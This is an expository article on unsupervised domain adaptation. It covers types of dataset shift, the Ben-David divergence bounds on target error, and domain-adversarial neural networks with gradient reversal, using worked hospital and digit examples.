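# Domain-adversarial training and closed-form discrepancy penalties for learning features that transfer between data distributions

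## What problem do these methods address?

Domain adaptation is the part of machine learning that deals with models trained on one kind of data and used on another. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that both sets of data come from the same probability distribution. When that assumption fails, accuracy usually drops, sometimes badly. One family of methods trains a neural network so that its internal description of an input looks statistically the same whichever distribution the input came from.

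A simple example uses MNIST, a collection of small images of white handwritten digits on a plain black background. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, built a second collection, MNIST-M, by blending each MNIST digit with a patch cut at random from a colour photograph. They took the absolute difference between the two images at every pixel and in every colour channel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the black background has value 0 and leaves the photograph unchanged, while a white stroke has value 1 and inverts the photograph's colours. People can still read these digits with little trouble, but a convolutional network trained only on MNIST gets roughly half of them right, because it learned from strokes and backgrounds of constant brightness, and both vary in MNIST-M.

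Labelling some MNIST-M images would fix this problem, but in many applications labels are expensive. Hospitals use different scanner settings, and a diagnostic system trained on one hospital's annotated images often does poorly at another. Computer graphics can supply any number of fully labelled street scenes, but real streets look different. Kouw and Loog (2019), in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*, trace the statistical problem to econometric work of the 1970s, when researchers estimated women's wages from data on working women and found that the results did not carry over to women in general.

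### The setting and its terms

A domain is a probability distribution p(x, y) over inputs x and labels y. Unsupervised domain adaptation means learning a predictor for a target domain from n labelled pairs (x, y) drawn from a source domain and n′ unlabelled inputs x drawn from the target domain. The aim is a low target error, the probability that the predictor mislabels a new target example. The method is called "unsupervised" even though only the target data lacks labels.

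The network consists of an encoder g, which maps an input x to a feature vector z = g(x), and a predictor h, which maps z to a label. The whole model computes h(g(x)). In a digit classifier, the encoder might be two or three convolutional layers and the predictor the layers after them.

### Three kinds of shift

The joint distribution p(x, y) factors as p(y | x) p(x) or as p(x | y) p(y), and shifts are usually classified by which factor stays fixed. In an invented example, x is the result of a screening test for a disease and y is whether the patient is ill. Of 1,000 patients at the source hospital, half are ill, and the test is positive for 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy.

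Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays fixed. Suppose the target hospital admits patients based partly on their test results, so that 740 of its 1,000 patients are positive.

| Test result | Source: healthy | Source: ill | Target: healthy | Target: ill | Share ill, both domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 100 | 400 | 148 | 592 | 80% |
| Negative | 400 | 100 | 208 | 52 | 20% |

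Under label shift, the class proportions p(y) change but p(x | y) stays fixed. Here the disease is more common among the target hospital's patients, 900 of whom are ill, and the test works as before.

| True state | Source: positive | Source: negative | Target: positive | Target: negative | Share positive, both domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 400 | 100 | 720 | 180 | 80% |
| Healthy | 100 | 400 | 20 | 80 | 20% |

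Under conditional shift, the relation between inputs and labels changes. In its pure form, p(y | x) changes while p(x) stays fixed. In an extreme case, the target hospital's laboratory records its results in the opposite code.

| Test result | Source: healthy | Source: ill | Target: healthy | Target: ill | Patients, both domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 100 | 400 | 400 | 100 | 500 |
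| Negative | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 500 |

The rule "positive means ill" is right for 800 patients at the source hospital and 200 at the target hospital, yet the unlabelled test results from the two hospitals look identical.

The names vary a good deal between papers. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) found that authors used "covariate shift" for incompatible things. They proposed definitions close to those above, but called label shift "prior probability shift" and conditional shift "concept shift". They tied covariate shift to problems where the inputs cause the label, and label shift to problems where the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. They considered cases in which both factors change at once impossible to solve. *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013) addressed one such case,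 in which p(y) and p(x | y) both change, but only by constraining how p(x | y) could change.

Some constraint of this sort is unavoidable. The covariate-shift and label-shift tables have the same target inputs, 740 positive results and 260 negative ones, so unlabelled target data cannot be used to distinguish them, however much is collected. But 644 patients are ill under covariate shift and 900 under label shift, which changes the best decision. Under covariate shift, a doctor does best to follow the test, which is right 800 times, while under label shift, calling everyone ill is best and is right 900 times. Tasche (2023) makes the general point that estimating class proportions in the target is ill-posed until one restricts the joint distributions under consideration. A restriction can make the problem easy. If one assumes label shift, the ill fraction p must satisfy 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) =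 0.74, which gives p = 0.9 without any target labels.

According to *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026), covariate shift and label shift are the most popular assumptions, partly because they are easy to compute with, but critics have called them insufficient for common adaptation tasks. Feature-learning methods often don't specify the kind of shift. For instance, *Learning from imperfect quantum data via unsupervised domain adaptation with classical shadows* (2026) explicitly allows both p(x) and p(y | x) to differ between the domains.

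### Why change the features?

Reweighting is the classical remedy when one of the two simpler assumptions holds. It leaves the inputs unchanged and multiplies the loss on each source example by a weight. The weight is w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x) under covariate shift and w(y) = p_T(y)/p_S(y) under label shift, where T is the target and S is the source. In the hospital example, the covariate-shift weights are 1.48 for a positive test and 0.52 for a negative one, and the label-shift weights are 1.8 for an ill patient and 0.2 for a healthy one.

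Reweighting works when the two domains overlap, but MNIST and MNIST-M barely do. Practically no MNIST-M image has a plain black background, so the weight w(x) is zero or nearly zero for every labelled MNIST image, which leaves almost no usable training data. This happens even though the shift from MNIST to MNIST-M formally looks like covariate shift, since any given image has the same correct label in both collections. The shift also fits the 2013 definition of conditional shift, because the class proportions stay the same while the appearance of each class changes, so the two categories are not mutually exclusive.

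The two collections do share the shape of the strokes. *SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of adaptation methods, describes this situation as subspace shift. The inputs differ between domains, but there is a function φ such that φ(x) has the same distribution in both and the label depends on φ(x) in the same way in both. A classifier that uses only φ(x) would then do equally well in both domains. For the digits, φ would have to keep the strokes and drop the colour and texture. Older subspace methods look for such a function by reducing the dimension of fixed inputs, while deep methods learn it as the encoder g.

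### The shared objective

Nearly all the deep methods that align features minimise some version of one expression over the encoder g and the predictor h:

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(h(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ · D(source features, target features)

The first term is the source loss, the average penalty ℓ for wrong predictions on the n labelled source examples. D is a discrepancy, a number that measures how far apart the distributions of g(x) are in the two domains. The trade-off weight λ sets how much the discrepancy counts. With λ = 0, this is ordinary training on the source, which papers use as the source-only baseline for their methods. Mapping every input to the same vector brings D to zero but leaves the predictor no information to tell inputs apart. The source loss discourages this, but if λ is very large the encoder can still do well by it.

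Methods differ mainly in the choice of D. In *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks* (2015), Long, Cao and colleagues compute it with a formula, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This is the squared distance between the averages of the two feature samples after a fixed transformation, and they sum it over the last three layers of the network. Ganin and colleagues instead train a second classifier to predict an example's domain from its features, and train the encoder to make that classifier fail.

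The expression determines what data the method needs. The source loss requires source inputs and their labels. The discrepancy requires inputs from both domains and a record of which domain each came from, which is already known. Neither term uses target labels, because the source loss sums over source examples only and D compares feature distributions without using class labels from either domain.

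This makes the approach widely applicable, but it is also the weak point. The subspace assumption requires the features to have the same distribution in both domains and the same relation to the labels. The objective enforces the first condition but cannot enforce the second, since permuting the labels of the entire target domain would leave every term unchanged. In the hospital with the reversed code, D is zero before training begins. Kouw and Loog warn more generally that matching the distributions of the data does not imply matching the distributions of labels given the data, which requires stronger conditions.

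### Two neighbouring settings

Fine-tuning continues training a source network on labelled target examples, which are unavailable in unsupervised adaptation. The two can be combined, and *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) analyses procedures that start from several adapted models and then fine-tune with a few target labels.

In domain generalisation, the model trains on one or more source domains without any target data, labelled or unlabelled. It is applied to the target only at test time, so there is no target sample for computing D during training.

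### The common test sets

Most of the evidence comes from a few image collections, each divided into several domains. An experimenter picks one domain as the source and another as the target, hides the target labels during training, and uses them afterwards to score the result. Each ordered pair of domains is a separate transfer task, so three domains give six tasks and four give twelve.

| Test set | Domains | Classes | Images |
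|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to MNIST-M | Plain digits; the same digits blended with photographs | 10 | 70,000 in MNIST |
| Office-31 | Amazon product pictures; office objects taken with a good camera (DSLR); the same with a webcam | 31 | 4,110 |
| Office-Home | Art; clip art; product pictures; ordinary photographs | 65 | 15,588 |
| VisDA-2017 | Renderings of 3D models; cropped photographs; cropped video frames | 12 | 280,157 |
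| DomainNet | Clip art; infographics; paintings; quick drawings from an online game; photographs; sketches | 345 | about 600,000 |

Office-31, often called Office, is small, and its domains differ greatly in size. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Image Classification via Structure-Conditioned Adversarial Learning* (2021) counts 2,817 images in the Amazon domain and 498 in the DSLR domain, or about 16 per class for DSLR. The DSLR and webcam domains are also similar, since they show the same office photographed with different cameras. *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017) introduced Office-Home, arguing that the older datasets were too small to train and evaluate deep networks. By 2018 many methods reached about 90% accuracy on Office. Peng, Huang and colleagues assembled DomainNet in *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2018) because scores on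 the existing datasets had begun to saturate.

VisDA tests whether a model trained on 152,397 synthetic renderings can recognise real objects. Researchers must choose λ and the other settings, but without target labels they can't directly measure which choice works best. Peng, Usman and colleagues (2017) observed in *VisDA* that many experimenters had quietly used labelled target data for this, which contradicts the premise of the task. They therefore supplied two target domains, 55,388 photographs for tuning and 72,372 video frames for the final test, so that a method tuned too closely to the photographs may do worse on the frames.

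## Why should matching feature distributions reduce target error?

Matching feature distributions is usually justified by an upper bound on target error. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006) bounds a predictor's target error by the sum of its source error, a distance between the two feature distributions, and the lowest combined error any single predictor can achieve on both domains. If the feature distributions match and this last term is small, a predictor with low source error must also have low target error. The original theorem contained a mistake, which *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation* (Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues, 2007) corrected. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) presents the corrected version in full.

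### The bound, step by step

Suppose for now that the encoder is fixed and that there are two classes. Let H be the set of predictors that training can choose from, such as all linear classifiers on the features. Let e_S(h) and e_T(h) be the source and target error of a predictor h. Let e_S(h, h′) be the probability that two predictors h and h′ disagree on a source example, and e_T(h, h′) the probability that they disagree on a target example. The whole argument relies on being able to measure disagreement from inputs without labels.

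Let h* be the predictor in H with the smallest sum of source and target error. That sum is the best joint error, e* = e_S(h*) + e_T(h*). Papers often write e* as λ or λ*, but it is unrelated to the trade-off weight λ in the training objective.

Whenever h mislabels an example, either h* mislabels it too or the two predictors disagree about it. The error of h is therefore at most the error of h* plus the disagreement between them. This is a triangle inequality, and in the target domain it gives

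e_T(h) ≤ e_T(h*) + e_T(h, h*).

The target disagreement is at most the source disagreement plus the gap between the two:

e_T(h, h*) ≤ e_S(h, h*) + |e_T(h, h*) − e_S(h, h*)|.

In the source domain, if h and h* disagree about an example, at least one of them is wrong, so

e_S(h, h*) ≤ e_S(h) + e_S(h*).

Putting the three lines together and collecting the two errors of h* into e* gives

e_T(h) ≤ e_S(h) + |e_T(h, h*) − e_S(h, h*)| + e*.

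The middle term still contains h*, which nobody can identify without target labels. The last step replaces it with the largest gap for any pair of predictors in H. Ben-David and colleagues define a divergence as twice that largest gap:

d_HΔH(S, T) = 2 · max |e_S(h, h′) − e_T(h, h′)|, over all h and h′ in H.

The result is

e_T(h) ≤ e_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + e*.

It holds for every h in H, so it holds for whichever predictor training happens to pick.

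### Why compare disagreements?

A simpler distance asks how differently the two domains fill the regions that single classifiers pick out. This is the H-divergence:

d_H(S, T) = 2 · max |P_S(h(z) = 1) − P_T(h(z) = 1)|, over all h in H.

The 2006 theorem used d_H in place of ½ d_HΔH. Its proof assumed that some member of H picks out exactly the set of points where h and h* disagree, but often no member does.

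Suppose a system sorts photographs into cows and camels from two features, the shape of the animal and the background. H contains a predictor that goes by shape, one that goes by background, and their opposites. In the source, all the cows stand on grass and all the camels on sand, and in the target it is the other way round. In both domains, half the animals are cow-shaped and half the backgrounds are grass, so d_H is 0. The shape predictor is always right, so e* is also 0. The background predictor has a source error of 0, so the 2006 bound would imply a target error of 0, but its target error is 1. The corrected bound accounts for this because the shape and background predictors never disagree in the source and always disagree in the target, which makes ½ d_HΔH equal to 1.

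Ganin and colleagues still use the older form of the theorem as the foundation of their method, so they require only that the domain classifier come from a class at least as rich as the label predictor's. The corrected theorem requires a class that can also represent the disagreements between two label predictors.

Papers also differ by a factor of two in how they define the divergence. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, drop the 2 from the definition because a constant factor is inessential. They should then also drop the ½ from the bound, but they keep it, so the printed inequality is too strong. For the cows and camels, it would cap the error at 0.5 when the error is actually 1. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extended the divergence to arbitrary loss functions, which makes it usable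 for linear regression.

### How rich should H be?

The choice of H determines which differences between the domains count. Zhao and colleagues describe the two extremes. In one, H contains only the constant functions "always 0" and "always 1". The divergence is then 0 for any pair of domains, because each function selects either every example or none. But with balanced classes, a constant predictor is wrong half the time in each domain, so e* is 1 and the bound is useless.

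If H contains every measurable function, the divergence equals the L1 distance between the two distributions, which is twice the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is therefore zero only when the distributions are identical. Such a rich class can make e* very small, but the divergence is usually large. For raw MNIST and MNIST-M images, which hardly overlap, it would be close to its maximum of 2.

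Ben-David and colleagues objected to the L1 distance because it counts differences that would not affect any predictor under consideration, and because nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. With continuous features, for example, samples practically never share a point, so a sufficiently flexible function can memorise which points came from which sample. Even two samples from the same distribution then look perfectly separable.

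A restricted H avoids this and, unlike reweighting, can also handle domains that do not overlap. Ben-David and colleagues point out in the 2010 paper that the divergence over pairs of predictors is large only if predictors in H disagree in the regions that just one domain covers.

With finite samples the bound needs one more term. Let v be the VC dimension of H, the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. For a linear classifier on k features this is k + 1. If d̂_HΔH is the divergence computed on m unlabelled examples from each domain, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

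e_T(h) ≤ e_S(h) + ½ d̂_HΔH + 4√[(2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m] + e*.

The square-root term allows for the chance that the samples look more alike than the domains are. It grows with the richness of H and shrinks with sample size. Replacing the true source error with the error on n labelled training examples adds a similar term, which shrinks as n grows.

These allowances are very large in practice. The 2010 paper used linear classifiers on 1,600 word features, with 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled product reviews per domain. With m = 6,000 and δ = 0.05, the square-root term alone is about 9, although no error can exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take nearly 100 million reviews from each domain. The paper acknowledges that its samples are much too small for the bound to give meaningful numbers.

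The theorem's value as a guide depends on whether its quantities track real errors. Blitzer and colleagues checked this on clothing reviews, using four other product types as sources and mixing in 1,000 labelled clothing reviews. They measured distance on a scale from 0 for indistinguishable domains to 1 for perfectly separable ones. The distance from clothing was 0.336 for kitchen appliances, 0.447 for electronics, 0.715 for DVDs and 0.78 for books. The more distant sources gave higher target error, as predicted, though four sources and a single target are thin evidence.

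### Estimating the divergence with a domain classifier

Computing the H-divergence turns out to be a classification problem. Label every source example 0 and every target example 1, in equal numbers, and train a classifier to tell them apart. Suppose it answers "target" for a fraction p_S of source examples and p_T of target examples. Its error is

ε = ½ (p_S + 1 − p_T),

which rearranges to p_T − p_S = 1 − 2ε. The left side is the difference in probability that appears in the H-divergence, and doubling it gives the proxy distance, 2(1 − 2ε). If the domain classifier can only guess, ε is 0.5 and the proxy distance is 0. An error of 0.25 gives a distance of 1, and an error of 0.1 gives 1.6. A perfect domain classifier gives the maximum, 2.

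The theorem requires an upper bound on d_HΔH, but this estimate can be too low. Finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors is computationally intractable in general, so researchers minimise a smoother loss. The resulting classifier may make more errors than the best one in H, which would lower the estimated distance. Even the best classifier in H would give only d_H, which Ben-David and colleagues note is a lower bound on d_HΔH. In the cows and camels example, a domain classifier from H could do no better than guess, so the proxy distance would be 0 even though the predictor fails on every target example.

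A low proxy distance therefore means that one kind of classifier failed to separate the domains. A more flexible classifier might separate them using the same features, so proxy distances are comparable only when they come from the same kind of classifier.

### What training can and cannot reduce

The 2006 paper stated its theorem for features rather than raw inputs, which connects it to deep learning. Changing the encoder changes the source error and the divergence, both of which can be measured during training. The paper suggested learning a representation that directly minimises a combination of the two. *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks* (Ajakan, Germain and colleagues, 2014) did this with a neural network, and Ganin and colleagues extended the method to deep architectures.

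An experiment in the 2006 paper shows why both quantities have to be low together. Ben-David and colleagues tagged words with their parts of speech, using 100 labelled sentences from the Wall Street Journal as the source and biomedical abstracts as the target. They compared three sets of features: the original ones, about 3 million yes-or-no indicators; 200 random combinations of these; and 200 combinations from structural correspondence learning, which describes words by how often they occur with "pivot" features common in both domains.

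| Features | Source training loss | Proxy distance | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random combinations | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.070 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

Distance alone was a poor predictor of target error here. The random combinations made the domains almost as hard to tell apart as structural correspondence learning did, but they lost much of the information about parts of speech. The best features had both a low loss and a low distance. They reduced the proxy distance from nearly its maximum to about a tenth of that maximum, but the gain over the original features was only 3.7 percentage points.

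The objective leaves out e* because measuring it requires target labels. Ben-David and colleagues noted in 2010 that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate e* accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. They assumed e* was negligible for product reviews, reasoning that some universal set of positive and negative words should work for every product.

In ordinary supervised learning, a bad choice of H is easy to detect, because no predictor in H will fit a large training set. In domain adaptation, a bad choice can go undetected. The 2006 paper notes that one can construct a labelling that some predictor in H matches perfectly in the source but that no predictor in H comes close to matching in the target. The paper assumes that such cases do not arise in realistic problems if H is rich enough, but the theorem offers no way to check this.

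The hospital example illustrates the danger. The rule "positive means ill" has a source error of 0.2. If H contains this rule, its opposite and the two constant rules, the bound works out as follows for the three target hospitals.

| Target hospital | Source error | ½ d_HΔH | e* | Bound | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.2 |
| Label shift | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.2 |
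| Reversed code | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The hospital with the reversed code has by far the highest target error of the three, yet it looks the safest on source error and divergence, the only columns that a researcher without target labels could fill in. For this hospital, any rule is wrong about a given test result in one domain as often as it is right about it in the other, so its source and target errors add up to 1. The first two rows show how loose the bound can be even when nothing goes wrong, since it allows an error of 0.84 where the actual error is 0.2.

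For a fixed encoder, e* is constant. When training changes the encoder, e* can change too, because h* has to work from the features rather than the original inputs. If the encoder maps inputs from different classes to the same features, no predictor can separate them and e* rises. Zhao and colleagues construct a case in which an encoder matches the two domains perfectly and e* rises from 0 to 1. An encoder can also lower e* by making the classes easier for a simple predictor to separate in both domains. Training that reduces source error and divergence may therefore raise or lower the total bound, and the objective does not include e* to show which.

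### An early anomaly

The early result that fits the theory least well came from product reviews. In *Domain Adaptation for Large-Scale Sentiment Classification*, Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) trained a stacked denoising autoencoder, a network that learns features by reconstructing an input from a damaged copy. They damaged each review by deleting words, usually about 80% of them. The network's training used no sentiment labels and no alignment term. They then trained a linear classifier on the new features for one type of product and tested it on another. Across four product types, the average transfer error was 16.7%, compared with 24.3% for the same kind of classifier on the original word features.

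The domains became easier to tell apart, so the proxy distance went up. If matching were the reason for the lower target error, they should have become harder to tell apart. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2012), in *Marginalized Denoising Autoencoders for Domain Adaptation*, found the same increase in proxy distance with a faster version of the autoencoder. Ganin and colleagues reproduced this result and wrote that it "seems to contradict the theory".

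This result is technically consistent with the theorem, which gives only an upper limit on the error, and an error can fall while its upper limit rises. But the theory was supposed to explain why some features transfer better than others, and here the term that alignment methods minimise rose even though the features transferred better.

Glorot and colleagues suggested that the autoencoder had separated information about the product from information about sentiment. To test this, they trained classifiers that rely on as few features as possible, on six tasks that distinguish two product types and five that classify sentiment. The two kinds of task shared many features when the classifiers used the original words, but far fewer when they used the autoencoder features. This fits the derivation of the bound quite well. Until its last step, the proof uses only the gap between how much h and h*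 disagree in one domain and how much they disagree in the other. If both predictors rely on sentiment features that behave alike across products, this gap is small, even if other features clearly reveal the product. The last step replaces this gap with the largest gap for any pair of predictors in H, including pairs that use only product features.

Chen and colleagues' simpler explanation was that the autoencoder learns generally better features, which help with any task, including telling domains apart. In their version, part of the effect follows from how they constructed the features. They appended the autoencoder's outputs to the original word features, and a linear classifier can always ignore the additions. The best domain classifier therefore could not get worse, so the divergence could not fall. Similarly, e* could not rise, because any predictor that worked on the original words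 was still available. This argument does not explain the result of Glorot and colleagues, who used the autoencoder's outputs alone.

The accuracies reported by Ganin and colleagues allow a rough comparison between aligning features and using better ones. Averaged over the twelve transfer tasks between the four product types, a small neural network scored 76.1% on the original features without alignment and 76.3% with it. On the features of Chen and colleagues, where the domains were easier to tell apart, the network scored 80.3% without alignment and 81.3% with it, and alignment sharply lowered the proxy distance. Reducing the divergence helped on this task, but much less than better features did.

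## How does domain-adversarial training work?

The aligned network in that comparison was a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN). In the earlier experiments, researchers fixed the features and then trained a domain classifier to measure how far apart the domains were. A DANN trains the encoder and the domain classifier together, with opposing objectives.

### Three networks and one objective

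A DANN adds a domain classifier d to the usual encoder g and predictor h. The domain classifier takes the features z = g(x) and outputs the probability that the example came from the target. It is needed only during training.

Let L_y be the average label loss on the source examples. Let L_d be the domain loss, which is the average of −log(1 − d(z)) over source examples plus the average of −log d(z) over target examples. L_d is low when the domain classifier recognises the domains well. The objective is

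E = L_y − λ L_d.

The goal of training is a saddle point of E, where the parameters of g and h minimise E and the parameters of d maximise it. Since L_d enters E with a minus sign, maximising E over d makes the domain classifier as accurate as possible. Minimising E over g makes it hard for even that classifier to tell which domain the features came from. In the shared objective for alignment methods, the discrepancy D is therefore −L_d, computed with the best available domain classifier.

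With learning rate μ, each training step makes three updates:

θ_h ← θ_h − μ ∂L_y/∂θ_h

θ_d ← θ_d − μλ ∂L_d/∂θ_d

θ_g ← θ_g − μ (∂L_y/∂θ_g − λ ∂L_d/∂θ_g)

The updates for h and d are ordinary gradient descent, each on its own loss. The update for g subtracts the domain gradient from the label gradient, whereas ordinary descent on L_y + λL_d would add them. Adding them would train the encoder to make the domains easier to tell apart.

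The corrected bound also requires the domain classifier d to be flexible enough to represent any disagreement between two label predictors. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) assumed such a classifier in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, the conference version of the work, and suggested building it from two copies of the label predictor and a small network that detects when the copies disagree. In their experiments, however, they used two or three fully connected layers and described this choice as somewhat arbitrary.

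### The gradient reversal layer

Deep learning libraries are built to run gradient descent on a single loss. To get the minus sign in the encoder's update, Ganin and colleagues insert a gradient reversal layer R between the encoder and the domain classifier. R returns its input unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −1 on the backward pass. No mathematical function does both, since the derivative of R(z) = z is 1, but libraries allow the forward and backward rules to be defined separately.

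The loss to implement is then

L_y + λ L_d, with d(R(g(x))) in place of d(g(x)).

The domain classifier comes after R, so the gradients of its own parameters don't pass through R, and it trains normally. The gradient from the domain classifier to the encoder passes through R, which flips its sign. One call to an ordinary optimiser therefore carries out all three updates.

The updates require a plus sign before λ, as in the conference version, but equation 18 of the journal paper has a minus sign. That minus would cancel the reversal for the encoder and train the domain classifier to make mistakes.

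### One update by hand

Suppose each input is a single number x and the encoder multiplies it by a weight w, so z = wx. The predictor gives class 1 the probability σ(vz), where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)). The domain classifier gives the target domain the probability σ(uz + b). The parameters start at w = v = u = 1 and b = −2.

The batch contains a source example with x = 1, which belongs to class 1, and a target example with x = 3, whose class is unknown. Their features are 1 and 3. The predictor gives the source example's correct class a probability of σ(1) = 0.731. The domain classifier gives the source example a 0.269 probability of being from the target and the target example a 0.731 probability, so it classifies both correctly but not very confidently.

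With μ = 0.1 and λ = 1, the updates are as follows.

| Parameter | Gradient of L_y | Gradient of L_d | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v (predictor) | −0.269 | 0 | 1 | 1.027 |
| u (domain classifier) | 0 | −0.538 | 1 | 1.054 |
| b (domain classifier) | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| w (encoder) | −0.269 | −0.538 | 1 | 0.973 |

The label loss alone would raise w to 1.027, because a larger feature increases the probability the predictor assigns to the right class. Raising w would also lower the domain loss by moving the two features further apart. Reversal changes the domain loss's gradient from −0.538 to +0.538, so the total gradient becomes 0.269 and w falls to 0.973. This shrinks the distance between the features from 2 to 1.946.

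With the printed minus sign, w would instead rise to 1.081 and u would fall to 0.946. The encoder would separate the domains while the domain classifier got worse at distinguishing them.

### The schedule for λ

At the start of training, the domain classifier has learned nothing, so the gradient it sends to the encoder is mostly noise. Ganin and colleagues therefore raise λ gradually:

λ = 2/(1 + exp(−10p)) − 1,

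where p is the fraction of training completed. This gives 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of training, 0.85 after a quarter and 0.99 at the halfway point. The warm-up is thus fairly short. They did not tune the constant 10.

The schedule applies only to the encoder. For the domain classifier they kept λ at 1, so that it would learn as fast as the predictor. The easiest way to arrange this is to move λ into the reversal layer, as in this pseudocode:

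```
for each training step, at progress p between 0 and 1:
    lam = 2 / (1 + exp(-10 * p)) - 1
    draw 64 source examples (x, y) and 64 target inputs x_t
    z, z_t = g(x), g(x_t)
    label_loss = mean_loss(h(z), y)
    # reverse: identity forwards, gradient times -lam backwards
    domain_loss = mean_loss(d(reverse(z, lam)), 0)
                + mean_loss(d(reverse(z_t, lam)), 1)
    backpropagate(label_loss + domain_loss)
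    update g, h and d by gradient descent
```

### The original experiments

Ganin and colleagues first tried the method on a two-dimensional toy problem. The source consisted of two interlocking crescents of 150 points each, one per class, and the target was the same shape rotated by 35 degrees. They trained an ordinary network and a DANN, each with 15 hidden units. Both classified the source correctly, but the ordinary network misclassified part of the target, while the DANN classified all of it correctly. Each hidden unit defines a line in the plane, and many of the ordinary network's lines roughly followed the rotation between the domains, but the DANN had no such lines.

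On Amazon product reviews, using the original word features, DANN beat the same network without alignment on nine of twelve tasks, tied on one and lost on two. The average gain was only 0.2 points, and eight of the nine wins were by half a point or less. A statistical test gave a probability of 0.87 that DANN was the better method, which Ganin and colleagues called significant, though it is below the usual threshold of 0.95.

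The gains on images were much larger. The image collections included SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers from Google Street View, and a set of about 500,000 synthetic digits that the researchers made from computer fonts to resemble SVHN.

| Source → target | Source-only baseline | DANN | Trained on target labels | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 52.3% | 76.7% | 96.0% | 56% |
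| Synthetic digits → SVHN | 86.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% | 80% |
| SVHN → MNIST | 54.9% | 73.9% | 99.4% | 43% |
| Synthetic → real traffic signs | 79.0% | 88.7% | 99.8% | 46% |
| Office: Amazon → Webcam | 64.2% | 73.0% | not reported | – |

On the Office tasks between the two similar camera domains, the baseline's accuracy was already above 96%, and DANN added 0.3 points in one direction and 1.4 in the other. DANN also matched pedestrians across cameras better than the baseline on all eight dataset pairs that Ganin and colleagues tried.

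DANN did not improve transfer from MNIST to SVHN, where the source-only network was weakest, scoring about 25% on the house numbers. Ganin and colleagues pointed to the difference in variety between the two datasets. A network trained on the varied SVHN images produced features in which the two domains already mixed, whereas a network trained only on MNIST kept them well apart.

These results come from small convolutional networks and from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, so they are now mainly of historical interest. They also differ between the two versions of the paper. The conference version reported 81.5% on MNIST-M and 67.3% from Amazon to Webcam, while the journal version reported 76.7% and 73.0%. The MNIST-M baseline also differed by about five points, so the gain over it was 24 points in both versions.

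### What an optimal domain classifier measures

Ganin and colleagues justified DANN with the H-divergence, which depends on how many examples a domain classifier gets wrong. But the domain classifier in a DANN minimises a logarithmic loss, and this changes what it measures. If d could be any function, the best choice at each feature vector z would be

d*(z) = p_T(z) / (p_S(z) + p_T(z)),

the actual probability that an example with those features came from the target, given equal numbers from each domain. Substituting this into the domain loss gives

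L_d = 2 log 2 − 2 JSD(S, T).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between S and T is JSD(S, T) = ½ KL(S‖M) + ½ KL(T‖M), where M is the average of the two distributions and KL(P‖M) is the average of log(P/M) over examples drawn from P. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to log 2, about 0.69, for distributions that do not overlap. If the domain classifier is optimal, the encoder minimises this divergence by maximising L_d.

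In the hospital example, half the source patients test positive, compared with 74% of the target patients under covariate or label shift. The best domain classifier gives a positive patient a 0.60 probability of coming from the target and a negative patient 0.34. Its loss is 1.324, slightly below the 2 log 2 = 1.386 it would get by guessing. The divergence is half the difference, or 0.031.

As with the proxy distance, a real domain classifier falls short of the optimum, so the domains look more alike than they are.

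### Why the gradient vanishes

Improving the domain classifier can make it less useful for training the encoder. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) explains why this happens in generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, cannot distinguish from real ones. The discriminator does the same job as the domain classifier in a DANN.

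If two distributions do not overlap, their Jensen-Shannon divergence is log 2 however far apart they are. Moving the features slightly doesn't change the divergence, so its gradient is zero. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that in this case there is a perfect discriminator that is constant around every example. They also proved that as a discriminator approaches the perfect one, the gradient it passes to the generator shrinks towards zero.

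In the worked example, the reversed gradient on the target feature was 0.269. Suppose the domain classifier trains longer and reaches u = 10 and b = −20, while the features stay at 1 and 3. The classifier now gives the target example a probability of 0.99995, so the reversed gradient is 10 × (1 − 0.99995), or about 0.0005. The encoder gets almost no signal, even though the features are as far apart as before.

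In one of Arjovsky and Bottou's experiments, a discriminator trained from scratch against a fixed generator reached perfect accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps. They attribute this partly to generated images occupying a very thin region of the space of all images. That explanation applies less directly to an encoder, which compresses its input and may fill its feature space. *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) gives a simpler reason that applies to both cases: a flexible classifier can memorise the finite samples used in training. Limiting the classifier's capacity or stopping its training early reduces the problem, but the right balance is hard to find.

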